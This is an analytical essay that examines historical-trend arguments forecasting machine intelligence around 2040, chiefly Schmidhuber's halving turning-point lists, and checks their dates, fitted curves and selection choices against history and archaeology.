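# Long-run trend arguments for machine intelligence and how to test them against history

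## What the argument claims and how it can be tested

A convergence argument is an argument that history is accelerating towards a limit at a definite date, when machine intelligence will arrive. Machine intelligence here means computers that match or surpass people across most mental work. The best-known version by an AI researcher comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist who works on neural networks. In his 2006 paper *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, he listed major events of the past 40,000 years, observed that the gaps between them kept halving, and put the end of the series at about 2040. He also asked whether the pattern was only a by-product of how people remember the past.

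The argument is appealing partly because a forecaster seems not to need to know how to build an intelligent machine. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called this kind of forecast an outside view. It starts from the historical record of similar cases and sets aside the details of the case at hand. Roodman (2020) takes an outside view of the world economy over 12,000 years in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, but warns that such a view should not automatically override others.

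### The four links

Any convergence argument has four links, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. A record of the past. It may be a list of turning points, meaning events that an author counts as major breaks in history, or a series of measurements such as world population. The dates may be wrong, or the author may have kept more recent events than distant ones.
2. A curve fitted to the record. Several curves may fit about equally well, and only some of them end at a date.
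3. An extrapolation to a convergence date, the date at which the fitted intervals shrink to zero or the fitted quantity becomes infinite. The world may leave the curve before then.
4. An identification of that date with machine intelligence. Something else may happen there, or nothing much.

A reader who gives each of the four links a 70 per cent chance of holding, provided the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 per cent.

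The identification with machine intelligence tends to get the least support, because neither a list of past events nor an equation for population contains anything about computers. Schmidhuber supports it with a separate trend in hardware. He expected single machines to approach the raw computing power of all human brains combined between 2030 and 2040, if hardware kept improving at its usual rate, and he argued that software would keep up. His case therefore combines an extrapolation of history with one of hardware, and it relies heavily on their dates agreeing.

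Other researchers fit similar curves but expect different outcomes. Roodman thinks that output could rise enormously, with AI as the most plausible cause, or that the human system could implode if growth destroys natural resources it depends on. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, treat the infinite value as a mathematical idealisation that signals an abrupt change of regime, like water turning to steam. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, accepts that simple functions describe billions of years of acceleration surprisingly well, but interprets the end date as an inflection point after which the pace of change falls. If Korotayev is right, the first two links are sound but the conclusion about machines does not follow.

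### How shrinking intervals can end at a date

Suppose the first interval between turning points is 80 years and each later interval is half the one before. The elapsed time after each interval is then 80, 120, 140, 150 and 155 years, and so on. The time left before year 160 always equals the interval that has just ended, so the total approaches 160 but never passes it. The first ten intervals take up all but 57 days of the 160 years. Infinitely many turning points therefore fit into a finite time, and a series that starts in 1880 converges on 2040.

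Intervals between events can shrink towards zero without implying a convergence date. If the nth interval is 80/n years, for example, the intervals run 80, 40, 26.7, 20 and so on, and their total grows without limit. A series that halves each time, starting from 80 years, has the same first two intervals and differs by less than seven years on the third. A convergence date requires intervals that keep falling by something like a constant factor, and an author with ten or twelve events has few intervals from which to establish that.

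### Three growth curves

Arguments from measured quantities need the same care. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so a quantity that grows by 1 per cent a year doubles about every 69 years, whatever its size. Hyperbolic growth has a percentage rate that rises with size. If the rate is 1 per cent a year at size 100, 2 per cent at 200 and 4 per cent at 400, successive doublings take 50, 25 and 12.5 years, and the quantity becomes infinite in year 100. Logistic growth is S-shaped, starting out nearly exponential and slowing as it nears a ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000, a quantity that grows at 1 per cent a year at size 100 grows at about 0.67 per cent at 400 and 0.22 per cent at 800.

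One equation covers the exponential and hyperbolic cases:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the quantity, t is time, s is a positive constant, and B is the scale effect, the power of the quantity's size to which its growth rate is proportional. Dividing both sides by y shows this directly, since the growth rate is then s·y^B. When B is 0 the growth rate is just s, which is exponential growth. When B is above 0, dividing by y^(1+B) and integrating gives

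y = (s·B·(T − t))^(−1/B)

so that y is proportional to (T − t)^(−1/B). T is the convergence date. Counting time from a starting size y₀, T equals y₀^(−B)/(s·B).

The time to the next doubling follows from the solution. Doubling y multiplies y^(−B) by 2^(−B), so the remaining time must shrink by that same factor, and the doubling takes

(T − t)(1 − 2^(−B))

With B = 1, each doubling takes half the time remaining before the convergence date. A quantity 160 years from that date doubles after 80 years, again after another 40, and again after another 20. These are the same halving intervals as before, so an author who counts events and an author who measures populations can make the same claim. With B = 0.5, each doubling takes 29 per cent of the remaining time.

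Johansen and Sornette point out that any positive scale effect, however small, sends the curve to infinity in finite time, but the date can be very far off. A quantity that starts at size 1 and grows at first by 2 per cent a year reaches infinity after 50 years if B is 1, after 500 if B is 0.1, and after 5,000 if B is 0.01. Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. Roodman describes a model by the economist Ronald Lee whose solutions are double exponentials, in which the growth rate rises but the quantity stays finite at every date.

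The next table starts all three curves at 100 with a growth rate of 1 per cent a year.

| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic (B = 1) | Logistic (ceiling 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 10 | 110.5 | 111.1 | 110.5 |
| 20 | 122.1 | 125.0 | 121.9 |
| 50 | 164.9 | 200.0 | 162.2 |
| 90 | 246.0 | 1,000.0 | 232.0 |
| 100 | 271.8 | infinite | 252.4 |

For the first twenty years, the highest and lowest values are never more than 3 per cent apart, which is much smaller than the error in any estimate of ancient population or output. An analyst can also adjust the curves, and raising the exponential rate to 1.1 per cent brings that curve within half a per cent of the hyperbolic one over the same period. The difference is clear by year 50, but by then half the time to the convergence date has passed.

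An analyst who has chosen a hyperbolic curve may still be unable to determine its date, T. The usual aid is a log-log plot, on which each step along either axis multiplies the value by a fixed factor. Plotted against the time remaining before T, hyperbolic growth gives a straight line with slope −1/B. But the analyst has to choose T before drawing the graph. Johansen and Sornette worked this way because direct fits to their data were "highly degenerate", meaning that many different solutions had almost the same error. They tried 2030, 2040 and 2050 on world population, and the curves for all three dates captured the recent acceleration. When they fitted the date by computer instead, they got 2078. Their headline date, 2052 give or take ten years, came from a curve with added oscillations.

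### Where the idea came from

The American historian Henry Adams worked out a version of the argument with specific dates in "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", an essay finished on 1 January 1909 and included in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. Adams supposed that each phase of human thought lasts the square root of the previous phase's length in years. He gave a Religious Phase 90,000 years and a Mechanical Phase 300, from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase of about seventeen and a half years would follow, then an Ethereal Phase of about four, bringing thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". He added that if the Mechanical Phase lasted a century longer, thought would reach that limit in about 2025.

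That century is a large difference to result from one judgement about when a phase closed. A worse defect is that the rule's results depend on the unit of time. Adams took the square root of 300 years and got seventeen and a half years, but 300 years is also 3,600 months, and the square root of that is 60 months, or five years. In years, the square roots also approach 1 and never reach 0, so the series ends only because Adams stopped it at the Ethereal Phase. He thought the end could bring control of cosmic forces or an indefinitely long stationary period.

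Schmidhuber borrowed the name for his convergence date from the "Omega point" of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, and traces the term to 1916. Teilhard used it to mean a spiritual destination, a final union of minds in which machines had no special part.

In 1947 the French writer François Meyer proposed a law of evolutionary acceleration covering both nature and human history. Roodman thinks Meyer may have been the first to identify such a law. He reports that Meyer based the human part on four dates: 4500 BCE, 550 BCE, 1100 CE and 1750 CE. The intervals between them are about 3,950, 1,650 and 650 years, each roughly two-fifths of the one before. If the intervals kept shrinking at that ratio, the dates would converge near 2190, a century and a half after Schmidhuber's date. Meyer explained the acceleration using Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which concerns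 the measurement of particles, and Roodman calls this explanation pseudoscientific.

The word "singularity" entered the discussion through an obituary, *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958). In it, Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, about technology that seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race". In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving normally, for instance by becoming infinite. Ulam gave the remark a single sentence, without data or a date. It follows von Neumann's worry that people might one day lose interest in science, so it doesn't read as a forecast of thinking machines.

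The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made superhuman intelligence the centre of the idea. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) noted that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind. Vinge forecast that superhuman intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. He based this largely on a few decades of steady improvement in computer hardware, so the forecast did not depend on a list of turning points. He also described what would happen if he were wrong. Hardware improvement would level off, nothing would ever "wake up" in even powerful machines, and there would be no runaway growth in intelligence.

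### Trend and mechanism

Vinge took his account of the runaway from a different kind of argument, which the British statistician I. J. Good published in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, presents the idea as a chain in which each generation of machines creates a more intelligent one.

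Good's argument doesn't need a historical trend. Suppose the first ultraintelligent machine takes two years to design its successor, and each successor takes half as long as the last. The intervals of 2, 1, 1/2 years and so on add up to four years, even if the previous ten thousand years showed no trend at all. If each design is harder than the last and takes twice as long, the intervals are 2, 4 and 8 years and there is no explosion. Evidence for or against Good's argument therefore has to come from AI research rather than archaeology, above all from how much each generation of systems speeds up work on the next. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. He was wrong, but his error doesn't weaken the mechanism he proposed. A missed date does much more damage to a trend argument, because the date is derived from the trend.

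The better trend arguments also propose a mechanism. Exponential growth needs no interaction between people. Two towns that each grow by 1 per cent a year also grow by 1 per cent when counted together. A positive scale effect does need some interaction, because size itself has to raise the growth rate. Roodman collects several proposals for how this could happen. The economist Simon Kuznets argued that a larger population contains more geniuses, whose discoveries everyone can use. Kenneth Arrow argued that accumulated investment teaches workers to produce more, and Ester Boserup that crowding pushes farmers towards better techniques. Johansen and Sornette derive the hyperbolic equation from the logistic one by letting the ceiling, the number of people the Earth can support, change over time. If technology raises that ceiling faster than the population grows, the ceiling stops holding growth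 back.

These mechanisms for growth in population and output depend on people. To extend them to machine intelligence, an author has to explain why machines would take over the human role in the loop, and why near the convergence date.

### Four tests

A test of the argument should start with the dates, because small errors matter when intervals are short. Turning points in 1880, 1960, 2000 and 2020 give intervals of 80, 40 and 20 years. Moving the third event to 1990 changes the intervals to 80, 30 and 30 years, so they no longer halve each time. A reader should look up each date independently and ask whether the author chose it before or after seeing the pattern.

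The next step is to test whether a null model, a simple process with no real acceleration, would produce the same pattern. For example, a historian might always pick events 160, 80, 40, 20 and 10 years back, because distant centuries get less room in the book. The intervals between these events are 80, 40, 20 and 10 years, and they converge on the present. The same historian writing in 1800 would find convergence on 1800. A list of turning points supports a convergence argument only if it differs from what such a habit would produce.

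An out-of-sample test compares a fitted curve with data the analyst did not use to fit it. In the table, the values up to year 20 are consistent with all three curves. For year 50, the hyperbolic curve predicts about 200, while the other two predict about 165 and 162. One measurement at year 50, accurate to 5 per cent, would therefore confirm or eliminate the hyperbolic curve but could not distinguish between the other two.

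Last, the author should state a mechanism precisely enough for someone to measure it. Kuznets's proposal can be tested by comparing the number of researchers with the rate of discovery, but Meyer's appeal to the uncertainty principle offers nothing to count. Even Kuznets's comparison needs care because, as Roodman points out, growth can keep accelerating while new ideas become harder to find, provided that people, capital and technology together bring more than proportional gains in output. Evidence that research is getting less productive would therefore count against only some versions of the argument, so the author has to say in advance which version is being tested.

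## Assembling the turning points: Schmidhuber's list of 2006

Schmidhuber's 2006 paper is good for practising date checks because it contains two records of the past that should agree. One is a short series of breakthroughs in computing, dated by calendar year. The other covers more than 40,000 years of human history and dates events only by how many years before 2040 they occurred. He published the computing series first, and the longer list takes its end date from that series.

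### The computing series

The series goes back to Schmidhuber (2003), *The New AI*, a survey of general learning methods with proofs of optimality. At the end he listed the "greatest moments" in computing history and extrapolated from them, calling the result a "very naive and speculative guess driven by wishful thinking". The 2006 paper repeats the series with fewer caveats. In the table, each gap runs from the middle of one period to the middle of the next.

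| Breakthrough | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Wilhelm Schickard's mechanical calculator | 1623 | |
| Charles Babbage's concept of a program-controlled computer | 1834–1840 | 214 years |
| Kurt Gödel on the limits of proof and computation, Alan Turing's reformulation, Konrad Zuse's working computer | 1931–1941 | 99 years |
| Tim Berners-Lee's World Wide Web | 1990 | 54 years |

Schmidhuber rounds the gaps to two centuries, one century and half a century. The next break should then follow a quarter of a century after 1990, by 2015. Further gaps of 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 years put later breaks in 2027, 2033 and 2036. A series of halving gaps adds up to twice its first gap, so a series that starts with 25 years lasts 50 years and converges in 2040. Schmidhuber states the date a little more loosely, expecting convergence "between 2030 and 2040".

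Three gaps give only two ratios between neighbouring gaps, 0.46 and 0.55. Both are close to the half that Schmidhuber's rule requires, but two numbers are weak evidence for a law. The ratios also depend on which date in each period the gaps are measured from. The last gap is 49 years if it is measured from Zuse's computer of 1941, and the halving rule then puts the next break in 2014 and the end of the series in 2039. If it is measured from Gödel's paper of 1931, the gap is 59 years and those dates move to 2019 and 2049.

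The omissions matter more. Schmidhuber leaves out the half-century after 1941, when switches got faster as relays gave way to tubes, transistors and chips, and calls this "rather predictable, incremental progress". Many historians of technology would give the transistor (1947) and the microprocessor (1971) their own entries. The gaps after 1936 would then be 11, 24 and 19 years, which don't follow the halving pattern. At the start of the series, he folds the calculators of Pascal (1640) and Leibniz (1670) into Schickard's entry. Both choices are defensible, but the halving pattern depends on them.

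### The lifetime list

Later in the 2006 paper, Schmidhuber extends the pattern to all human history since modern humans left Africa. His unit is a lifetime of 80 years, an age many people reached throughout recorded history even when child mortality kept the average lifespan much lower. Each entry in his list lies 2^n lifetimes before 2040, starting at n = 9 and continuing down to fractions of a lifetime. He describes the entries as the subjects of the major chapters in history books.

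Subtracting the lifetimes from 2040 gives the calendar dates below. The BCE dates are off by one year because they ignore the missing year zero.

| Lifetimes before 2040 | Date | Range within 10 per cent | Schmidhuber's events (shortened) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 38,920 BCE | 43,016–34,824 BCE | Modern humans start colonising the world from Africa |
| 256 | 18,440 BCE | 20,488–16,392 BCE | Bow and arrow |
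| 128 | 8200 BCE | 9224–7176 BCE | Farming, first permanent settlements |
| 64 | 3080 BCE | 3592–2568 BCE | Writing, first high civilisations in Sumer and Egypt |
| 32 | 520 BCE | 776–264 BCE | Greek democracy, science and philosophy; major Asian religions |
| 16 | 760 | 632–888 | Printing in China; spread of Islamic science and culture |
| 8 | 1400 | 1336–1464 | Largest empire ever, voyages of exploration, guns, Renaissance, Western printing, Reformation |
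| 4 | 1720 | 1688–1752 | Enlightenment, first steam engines, first flying machines |
| 2 | 1880 | 1864–1896 | Combustion engines, cheap electricity, germ theory |
| 1 | 1960 | 1952–1968 | First commercial computers and spacecraft, structure of DNA |
| 1/2 | 2000 | 1996–2004 | Personal computers, the Web, a mathematical theory of universal AI |
| 1/4 | 2020 | 2018–2022 | Still in the future when he wrote |

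Schmidhuber gives every date an error of "not much more than 10 percent". The table's ranges apply that error to the time between each date and 2040, so the first entry can be wrong by 4,096 years in either direction and the 1960 entry by eight.

Schmidhuber started with a pattern and matched events to it, whereas an analyst would normally collect dates first and then look for a pattern. The dates in his table therefore come from his scale, and plotting them will produce a perfect series of halvings whatever happened in history. The list can serve as evidence only if someone dates the events independently of the scale.

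### How the dates hold up

The first entry, at 40,960 years, is too recent. Geneticists trace almost all the ancestry of people outside Africa to a dispersal that most of them place between 70,000 and 50,000 years ago. The dispersal can't have been much later, because the migrants' descendants were mixing with Neanderthals in Eurasia by about 50,000 years ago. Even 50,000 years is 22 per cent above the list's figure. Other groups left Africa far earlier. A modern human jaw from Misliya Cave in Israel is at least 177,000 years old, though these early migrants seem to have contributed little to the ancestry of people alive today.

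Schmidhuber's date roughly fits the settlement of Europe, but not the departure from Africa. Elsewhere in the paper, he begins the list with the appearance of Cro-Magnon man, an old name for the early modern humans of Europe. Archaeologists have found modern human remains at Bacho Kiro Cave in Bulgaria that are about 45,000 years old, at the edge of his range.

The bow and arrow is further off, since neither the earliest likely arrowheads nor the oldest known wooden arrows date to around 20,480 years ago. Bows rot, so archaeologists mostly infer their use from small stone and bone points with the right size, damage and traces of glue. Such points are about 64,000 years old at Sibudu Cave in South Africa and about 54,000 years old at Grotte Mandrin in France. Some archaeologists think these points could have come from light spears instead. The oldest known wooden arrows, from Stellmoor in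 Germany, are roughly 12,000 years old.

These two misses badly damage the oldest part of the pattern. On current evidence, people were probably using bows at about the time of the main dispersal from Africa, or even earlier. Farming followed some 40,000 to 50,000 years later. The scale requires ages that halve from 41,000 to 20,000 to 10,000 years, but the archaeological record has two events of similar age followed by one about a fifth as old.

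Farming itself fits better, since domesticated wheat and barley appear in the Near East around 10,500 years ago, within a few per cent of the date on the scale. People there had been sowing wild cereals since about 11,500 years ago, just outside the 10 per cent margin. "First permanent settlements" is a worse fit, because the Natufian people of the eastern Mediterranean lived in year-round villages about 14,500 years ago, well before they farmed.

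Writing fits comfortably within the range, since the earliest clay tablets from Uruk, in modern Iraq, and the earliest inscribed labels from Abydos, in Egypt, both date from between about 3400 and 3200 BCE. Printing also fits, since most historians date its invention to around 700. The oldest surviving prints on paper come from eighth-century Korea and Japan, which learned the technique from China, and the oldest dated printed book is a Chinese *Diamond Sutra* of 868. Movable type, which the Chinese craftsman Bi Sheng devised in the 1040s, would have fallen about 150 years outside the range.

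Most of the remaining entries contain several developments each, so they can succeed and fail at the same time.

| Date on the scale | Within 10 per cent | Outside |
|---|---|---|
| 520 BCE | Democratic reforms in Athens (508 BCE), Euclid's proofs (about 300 BCE) | Indian rules for calculating with zero (628 CE) |
| 1400 | Chinese fleets under Zheng He (1405–1433), Gutenberg's press (about 1450) | Mongol Empire at its largest (about 1279), first guns (by the late 1200s), Reformation (1517) |
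| 1720 | Steam engines of Savery (1698) and Newcomen (1712) | Start of the Industrial Revolution (about 1760), first balloon flights with passengers (1783) |
| 1880 | Otto's engine (1876), Edison's first power station in New York (1882), Koch's discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium (1882) | Darwin's *Origin of Species* (1859), European empires at their largest (about 1914–1920) |
| 1960 | Structure of DNA (1953), first satellite (1957), fastest population growth (1960s) | First commercial computers (1951) |
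| 2000 | Theory of universal AI (from 2000) | IBM's personal computer (1981), the Web (1990) |

Some of the misses are trivial, such as a computer that went on sale in 1951 rather than 1952, and are no reason to reject a theory of history. The 2000 entry is more serious because both inventions that define it, the personal computer and the Web, fall outside its range. The only item left is a theory by Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who worked on it under Schmidhuber's research grant, and Schmidhuber himself asks whether anyone will consider it a milestone.

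Eight of the eleven past entries have at least one of their main events in the right place. The entries for the dispersal from Africa and the bow and arrow do not, and the 2000 entry passes only if Hutter's theory counts. A sceptic might expect a lower score, but the more freedom Schmidhuber had in choosing the events, the less impressive the result is.

### Where the freedom lies

Schmidhuber had a good deal of freedom in choosing events, and the ranges in the table already cover a large part of history. On a logarithmic scale, where each halving of the time before 2040 takes up the same space, a range of 10 per cent either way occupies ln(1.1/0.9)/ln 2, or 29 per cent, of the distance between one entry and the next. An event placed on that scale at random therefore has a 29 per cent chance of falling within 10 per cent of an entry. If an author can choose among four independent candidates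 for each entry, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − 0.71⁴, or about 75 per cent, so the author would expect to find a fit for about eight of the eleven entries.

That is only an illustration, because no one knows how many candidates Schmidhuber considered. But four candidates is a modest number for a period such as the late Middle Ages, since his entry for 1400 alone lists nine developments, from the Mongol Empire to the beginning of the Scientific Revolution.

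Schmidhuber treats nearly three centuries of events as one turning point, which hides the gaps between them. Suppose a historian counted the Mongol peak (1279), Zheng He's first voyage (1405), Gutenberg's press (1450), the Reformation (1517) and Copernicus's book on the solar system (1543) as separate turning points, followed by Newcomen's steam engine (1712). The gaps would be 126, 45, 67, 26 and 169 years, so history would seem to speed up through the Renaissance and then slow down sharply. Schmidhuber's grouping avoids this pattern, yet he gives the forty years between 1960 and 2000 two entries.

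Leaving out events also helps the list fit its pattern. Both world wars and the atomic bomb fall between the 1880 and 1960 entries, outside the range of either. The same is true of the French Revolution (1789), between 1720 and 1880, and of the beginnings of Christianity, between 520 BCE and 760. Columbus's voyage of 1492 misses the 1400 entry by 28 years. An author can often replace an event that doesn't fit with a related one that has a better date. The companion paper *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (Schmidhuber, 2006) keeps every date but changes some of the events. Its 1960 entry includes the nuclear stalemate between the superpowers, and its 2000 entry includes the dismantling of the majority of the most destructive weapons after the Cold War.

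A defender could use the same method to rescue the entry for 18,440 BCE. In 2012 archaeologists reported pottery about 20,000 years old from Xianrendong Cave in China, which is almost exactly the date the scale predicts for a turning point. "Invention of pottery" would be a reasonable entry. This is more worrying than the original mistake, because it means the pattern can survive unchanged when a badly wrong date is corrected.

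The unit is another choice. Eighty years is a reasonable figure for a long life, but it fixes where all the entries fall. With a unit of 100 years, every entry would be a quarter further from 2040, and the recent ones would fall in 1640, 1840, 1940 and 1990, which are the dates of the computing series. Schmidhuber's two records share a ratio and an end date but use different units, so none of the four computing breakthroughs comes within 10 per cent of any entry on the lifetime list.

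Schmidhuber uses the Web in both records, but it stands 50 years before the end in one and 40 in the other. He could reply that computing has its own rhythm and needn't break at the same moments as the rest of history, but that wouldn't explain why a shared event has two positions. The next break also has two dates, 2015 in the computing series and 2020 in the lifetime list. The main 2006 paper gives no date for the quarter-lifetime entry and refers readers to its introduction, which gives 2015. The companion paper gives "around 2020".

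Finally, there is the end date. The oldest entries hardly constrain it. If the end were 2100 instead of 2040, the first entry would move by 60 years in 41,000, and even the entry for Chinese printing would move by less than 5 per cent of its age. The next three entries would shift to 1460, 1780 and 1940. An author who preferred 2100 could fill them easily:

- 1460: Gutenberg's press, Columbus and the Reformation
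- 1780: James Watt's improved steam engine, the first balloons and the French Revolution
- 1940: penicillin, the atomic bomb and the first electronic computers

These are arguably as strong as Schmidhuber's entries for 1400, 1720 and 1880, but using them leaves no place for the Web. So the argument for 2040 over 2100 depends on a handful of events since about 1700, and the 40,000 years of earlier history add almost nothing to it.

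### The 2012 update

Schmidhuber revised the paper in 2012 and kept both the halving and the 2040 date. He changed only one forecast, moving the next radical break in computing from "by 2015" to "before 2020". He still expected it a quarter of a century after the Web, and 25 years after 1990 is 2015, so the extra years don't come from the series. He also made it a question whether the remaining revolutions would converge around 2040.

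The events changed more than the dates did. In 2012 Schmidhuber gave the entry for 520 BCE a new heading, the Axial Age, which is Karl Jaspers's name for the centuries when several of the great religious and philosophical traditions took shape. He also added the Persian Empire to that entry and called it the only empire ever to contain almost half of humankind, although in 2006 he had written that the empire in the 1400 entry probably held more than half. He kept the Mongol Empire but described it more weakly, as the most dominant empire of the past 2,500 years. He also changed the steam engines that started the Industrial Revolution from "first" to "improved". This is more accurate, but if it refers to Watt's engine, which he patented in 1769, the event now falls outside the range around 1720.

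He added an entry for 2030, an eighth of a lifetime before the end. He expected the number of people then to roughly match the number of neurons in a brain's grey matter, and wondered whether digital connections would by then have joined people into a kind of super-brain. The companion paper of 2006 already had an entry at this point, about self-improving programs, and the 2012 version combines the two ideas.

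Schmidhuber also wrote in 2012 that, after 10,000 years of civilisation, it "would not matter much" if his date were off by a few decades. That is fair when considering history as a whole, but it is hard to reconcile with the error he states for recent entries. If the end came in 2070, the events of 1960 would lie 110 years before it instead of 80, which is 38 per cent longer, and those of 2000 would lie 70 years before it instead of 40.

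### Back to the Big Bang

A much longer version appears in Schmidhuber (2022), *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning*, though he says he found the pattern in 2014. It starts with the Big Bang 13.8 billion years ago, and each turning point is a quarter, rather than half, as far from the end as the one before. The end is still "2040 or so", and he says the errors are mostly below 10 per cent.

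The first divisions give the origin of life (3.5 billion years ago), mobile animal-like life (900 million), mammals (220 million), primates (55 million) and hominids (13 million). The next are stone tools (3.5 million), controlled fire (800,000), anatomically modern humans (200,000) and behaviourally modern humans who spread over the world (50,000). The remaining past points are farming, the Iron Age, guns, the Industrial Revolution and the years around 1990. The last point falls 13 years before the end, and he rounds its date to 2030.

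Several of these dates agree well with current research, including those for life, mammals and stone tools. The date of 900 million years ago for animals is a poor match, because the oldest animal fossils that most palaeontologists accept are about 575 million years old. Fossils from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco show that early members of our species lived around 300,000 years ago, although Schmidhuber only says that modern humans "became prominent" 200,000 years ago, which is much harder to date. A random event is half as likely to fit a pattern based on a factor of four as one based on a factor of two, because ranges of 10 per cent now cover only about 14 per cent of the logarithmic scale. But the history of life on Earth contains a huge number of events to choose from. Schmidhuber does not use the rise of oxygen in the atmosphere about 2.4 billion years ago or the burst of new animal forms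 in the Cambrian period about 540 million years ago, both of which fall between his points.

Where the two lists overlap, they can be compared directly. The figures are years before 2040.

| Turning point | Lifetime list (2006) | Big Bang version (2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans spread over the world | 40,960 | about 50,000 |
| Farming | 10,240 | about 13,000 |
| Guns in China | 640 | about 800 |
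| Industrial Revolution and steam engines | 320 | about 200 |
| Personal computers and the Web | 40 | about 50 |

Every date has moved by more than 20 per cent. Four of them moved away from 2040 by about a quarter, the difference between a unit of 80 years and a unit of 100. Repeatedly dividing 13.8 billion years by four happens to give about 820, 206 and 51 years before the end, close to the 800, 200 and 50 of a scale based on centuries. The Big Bang version is therefore nearly an extension of the old computing series, with every second point left out, and it is incompatible with the lifetime list. The Industrial Revolution had to move the other way, from the early eighteenth century to the mid-nineteenth, because the new scale has no point at 1720.

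The 2022 list has a better date for the spread of modern humans, 50,000 years ago instead of 41,000. But farming, one of the best entries on the old list, is now dated too early by the standard of domesticated crops. Writing, called "the most important invention of recorded history" in 2006, is gone because it would have fallen between farming and the Iron Age, where a scale of quarters has no turning point. Chinese printing dropped out for the same reason.

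Schmidhuber says he also tried thirds, fifths and harmonic proportions, but only quarters seemed to work. Anyone judging the fit has to allow for those other attempts. If each of the four had a 10 per cent chance of looking convincing by luck, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would was 34 per cent. The halves he used in 2006 were a fifth attempt, which raises the figure to 41 per cent. He has changed the ratio, unit and starting point, but the end date is still the one he first took from the computing series in 2003.

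## Fitting a curve to the turning points

Forecasting from a list of dates requires fitting a curve to them, and the choice of curve can reverse the forecast. The clearest case is a list of 28 turning points, from the Big Bang to the Internet, that the physicist and business forecaster Theodore Modis published in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002). The American inventor Ray Kurzweil used it as evidence that change would keep accelerating towards 2045. Modis concluded that change had been fastest in about 1990 and would slow down. Korotayev found that the same events follow a hyperbola that becomes infinite in 2029, though he doesn't expect the world to follow it that far.

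### Kurzweil's plot

In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil put fifteen lists of major events on one log-log plot. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis shows how long the next one took to arrive. In Modis's list, for example, the first mammals appeared 210 million years before 2000, and flowering plants followed 80 million years later, an interval equal to 38 per cent of the mammals' age. Writing and the wheel date from 4,907 years before 2000, and the next turning point, Greek democracy and the Buddha, came 2,470 years later (50 per cent). The Renaissance dates from 539 years before 2000, and the Industrial Revolution followed 316 years later (59 per cent). When intervals stay near half the age, the points fall close to a straight line, which Kurzweil reads as a single acceleration across biology and technology.

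Kurzweil can't get a date for the singularity from the line, because he measures every age from the present, so the intervals shrink to zero at whatever moment he counts as the present. He gets his date of 2045 from trends in computing.

He also calls the pattern exponential. Korotayev objects that an exponential curve never becomes infinite and that the events follow a hyperbola. The two are describing the same curve on different axes. If each interval is half the one before, the rate of turning points doubles with every event, so it grows exponentially when the horizontal axis counts events. Because the events come faster and faster, the same rate grows hyperbolically when plotted against calendar years.

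Kurzweil answers the point about infinity in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'* (Kurzweil, 2006). He explains that he borrowed the word "singularity" from black holes and uses it to mean the event horizon, beyond which an outsider can hardly see. His forecast requires very fast change, but not infinitely fast change.

### Two hyperbolas, two years apart

Korotayev converted each interval into a rate by dividing one year by it, as the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had done with a list of his own. The 50 years between modern physics (1900) and the discoveries of nuclear energy and DNA (1950) give a rate of 1/50, or 0.02 turning points a year. Korotayev then fitted

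y = C/(T − t)^β

where y is the rate, t is the calendar year, T is the convergence date, and C and β are constants. He chose the T that left the smallest squared errors. His 2018 analysis, which he reprinted in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (Korotayev, 2025), gives these results:

| List | Fitted curve | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Modis, 27 events from the Milky Way to the Internet | y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003 | 0.9989 |
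| Panov, 20 events from the origin of life to 1991 | y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01 | 0.9991 |

R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit. An exponential in calendar time has an R² of only 0.28 on Modis's list.

Both values of β are so close to 1 that Korotayev drops the exponent. With C at about 2, the rate is then about 2/(T − t), so the next interval is about (T − t)/2, or half the time left. This is Schmidhuber's halving rule with an end date eleven years earlier.

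Korotayev was most impressed that both lists gave an exponent so close to 1. He was also impressed that their convergence dates were only two years apart, because the lists were independent. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, neither knew of the other, and they had no source in common. Their choices hardly match for long stretches. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten turning points and Panov has seven, mostly for different events.

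The agreement on the date looks less striking given how the two lists end. Both have a turning point in 1950, followed by the collapse of the Communist bloc in 1991 in Panov's list and the Internet in 1995 in Modis's. If each interval is half the time remaining at its start, these last intervals of 41 and 45 years alone put the end in 2032 and 2040. Including the earlier events makes those dates slightly earlier but can't move them far.

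*The 21st Century Singularity and Mathematical Modeling of the Planetary History* (Korotayev, 2017) reports that Panov's own fit to his series has a shrinkage factor of 2.67 and a convergence date of 2004. Changing the fitting method therefore moves the date by 23 years on almost the same data.

### What an R² of 0.999 is worth

The curve fits well overall but still misses some intervals badly. For the first stone tools, 2.2 million years ago, Korotayev's simplified equation gives an interval of 1.07 million years. The interval in Modis's list is 1.65 million, which is 54 per cent longer. This error barely affects R² because the intervals run from 45 years to 6 billion, a range of more than a hundred million to one. On a logarithmic scale that wide, a 54 per cent difference is small, and any curve that gets the intervals' orders of magnitude right will have a high R².

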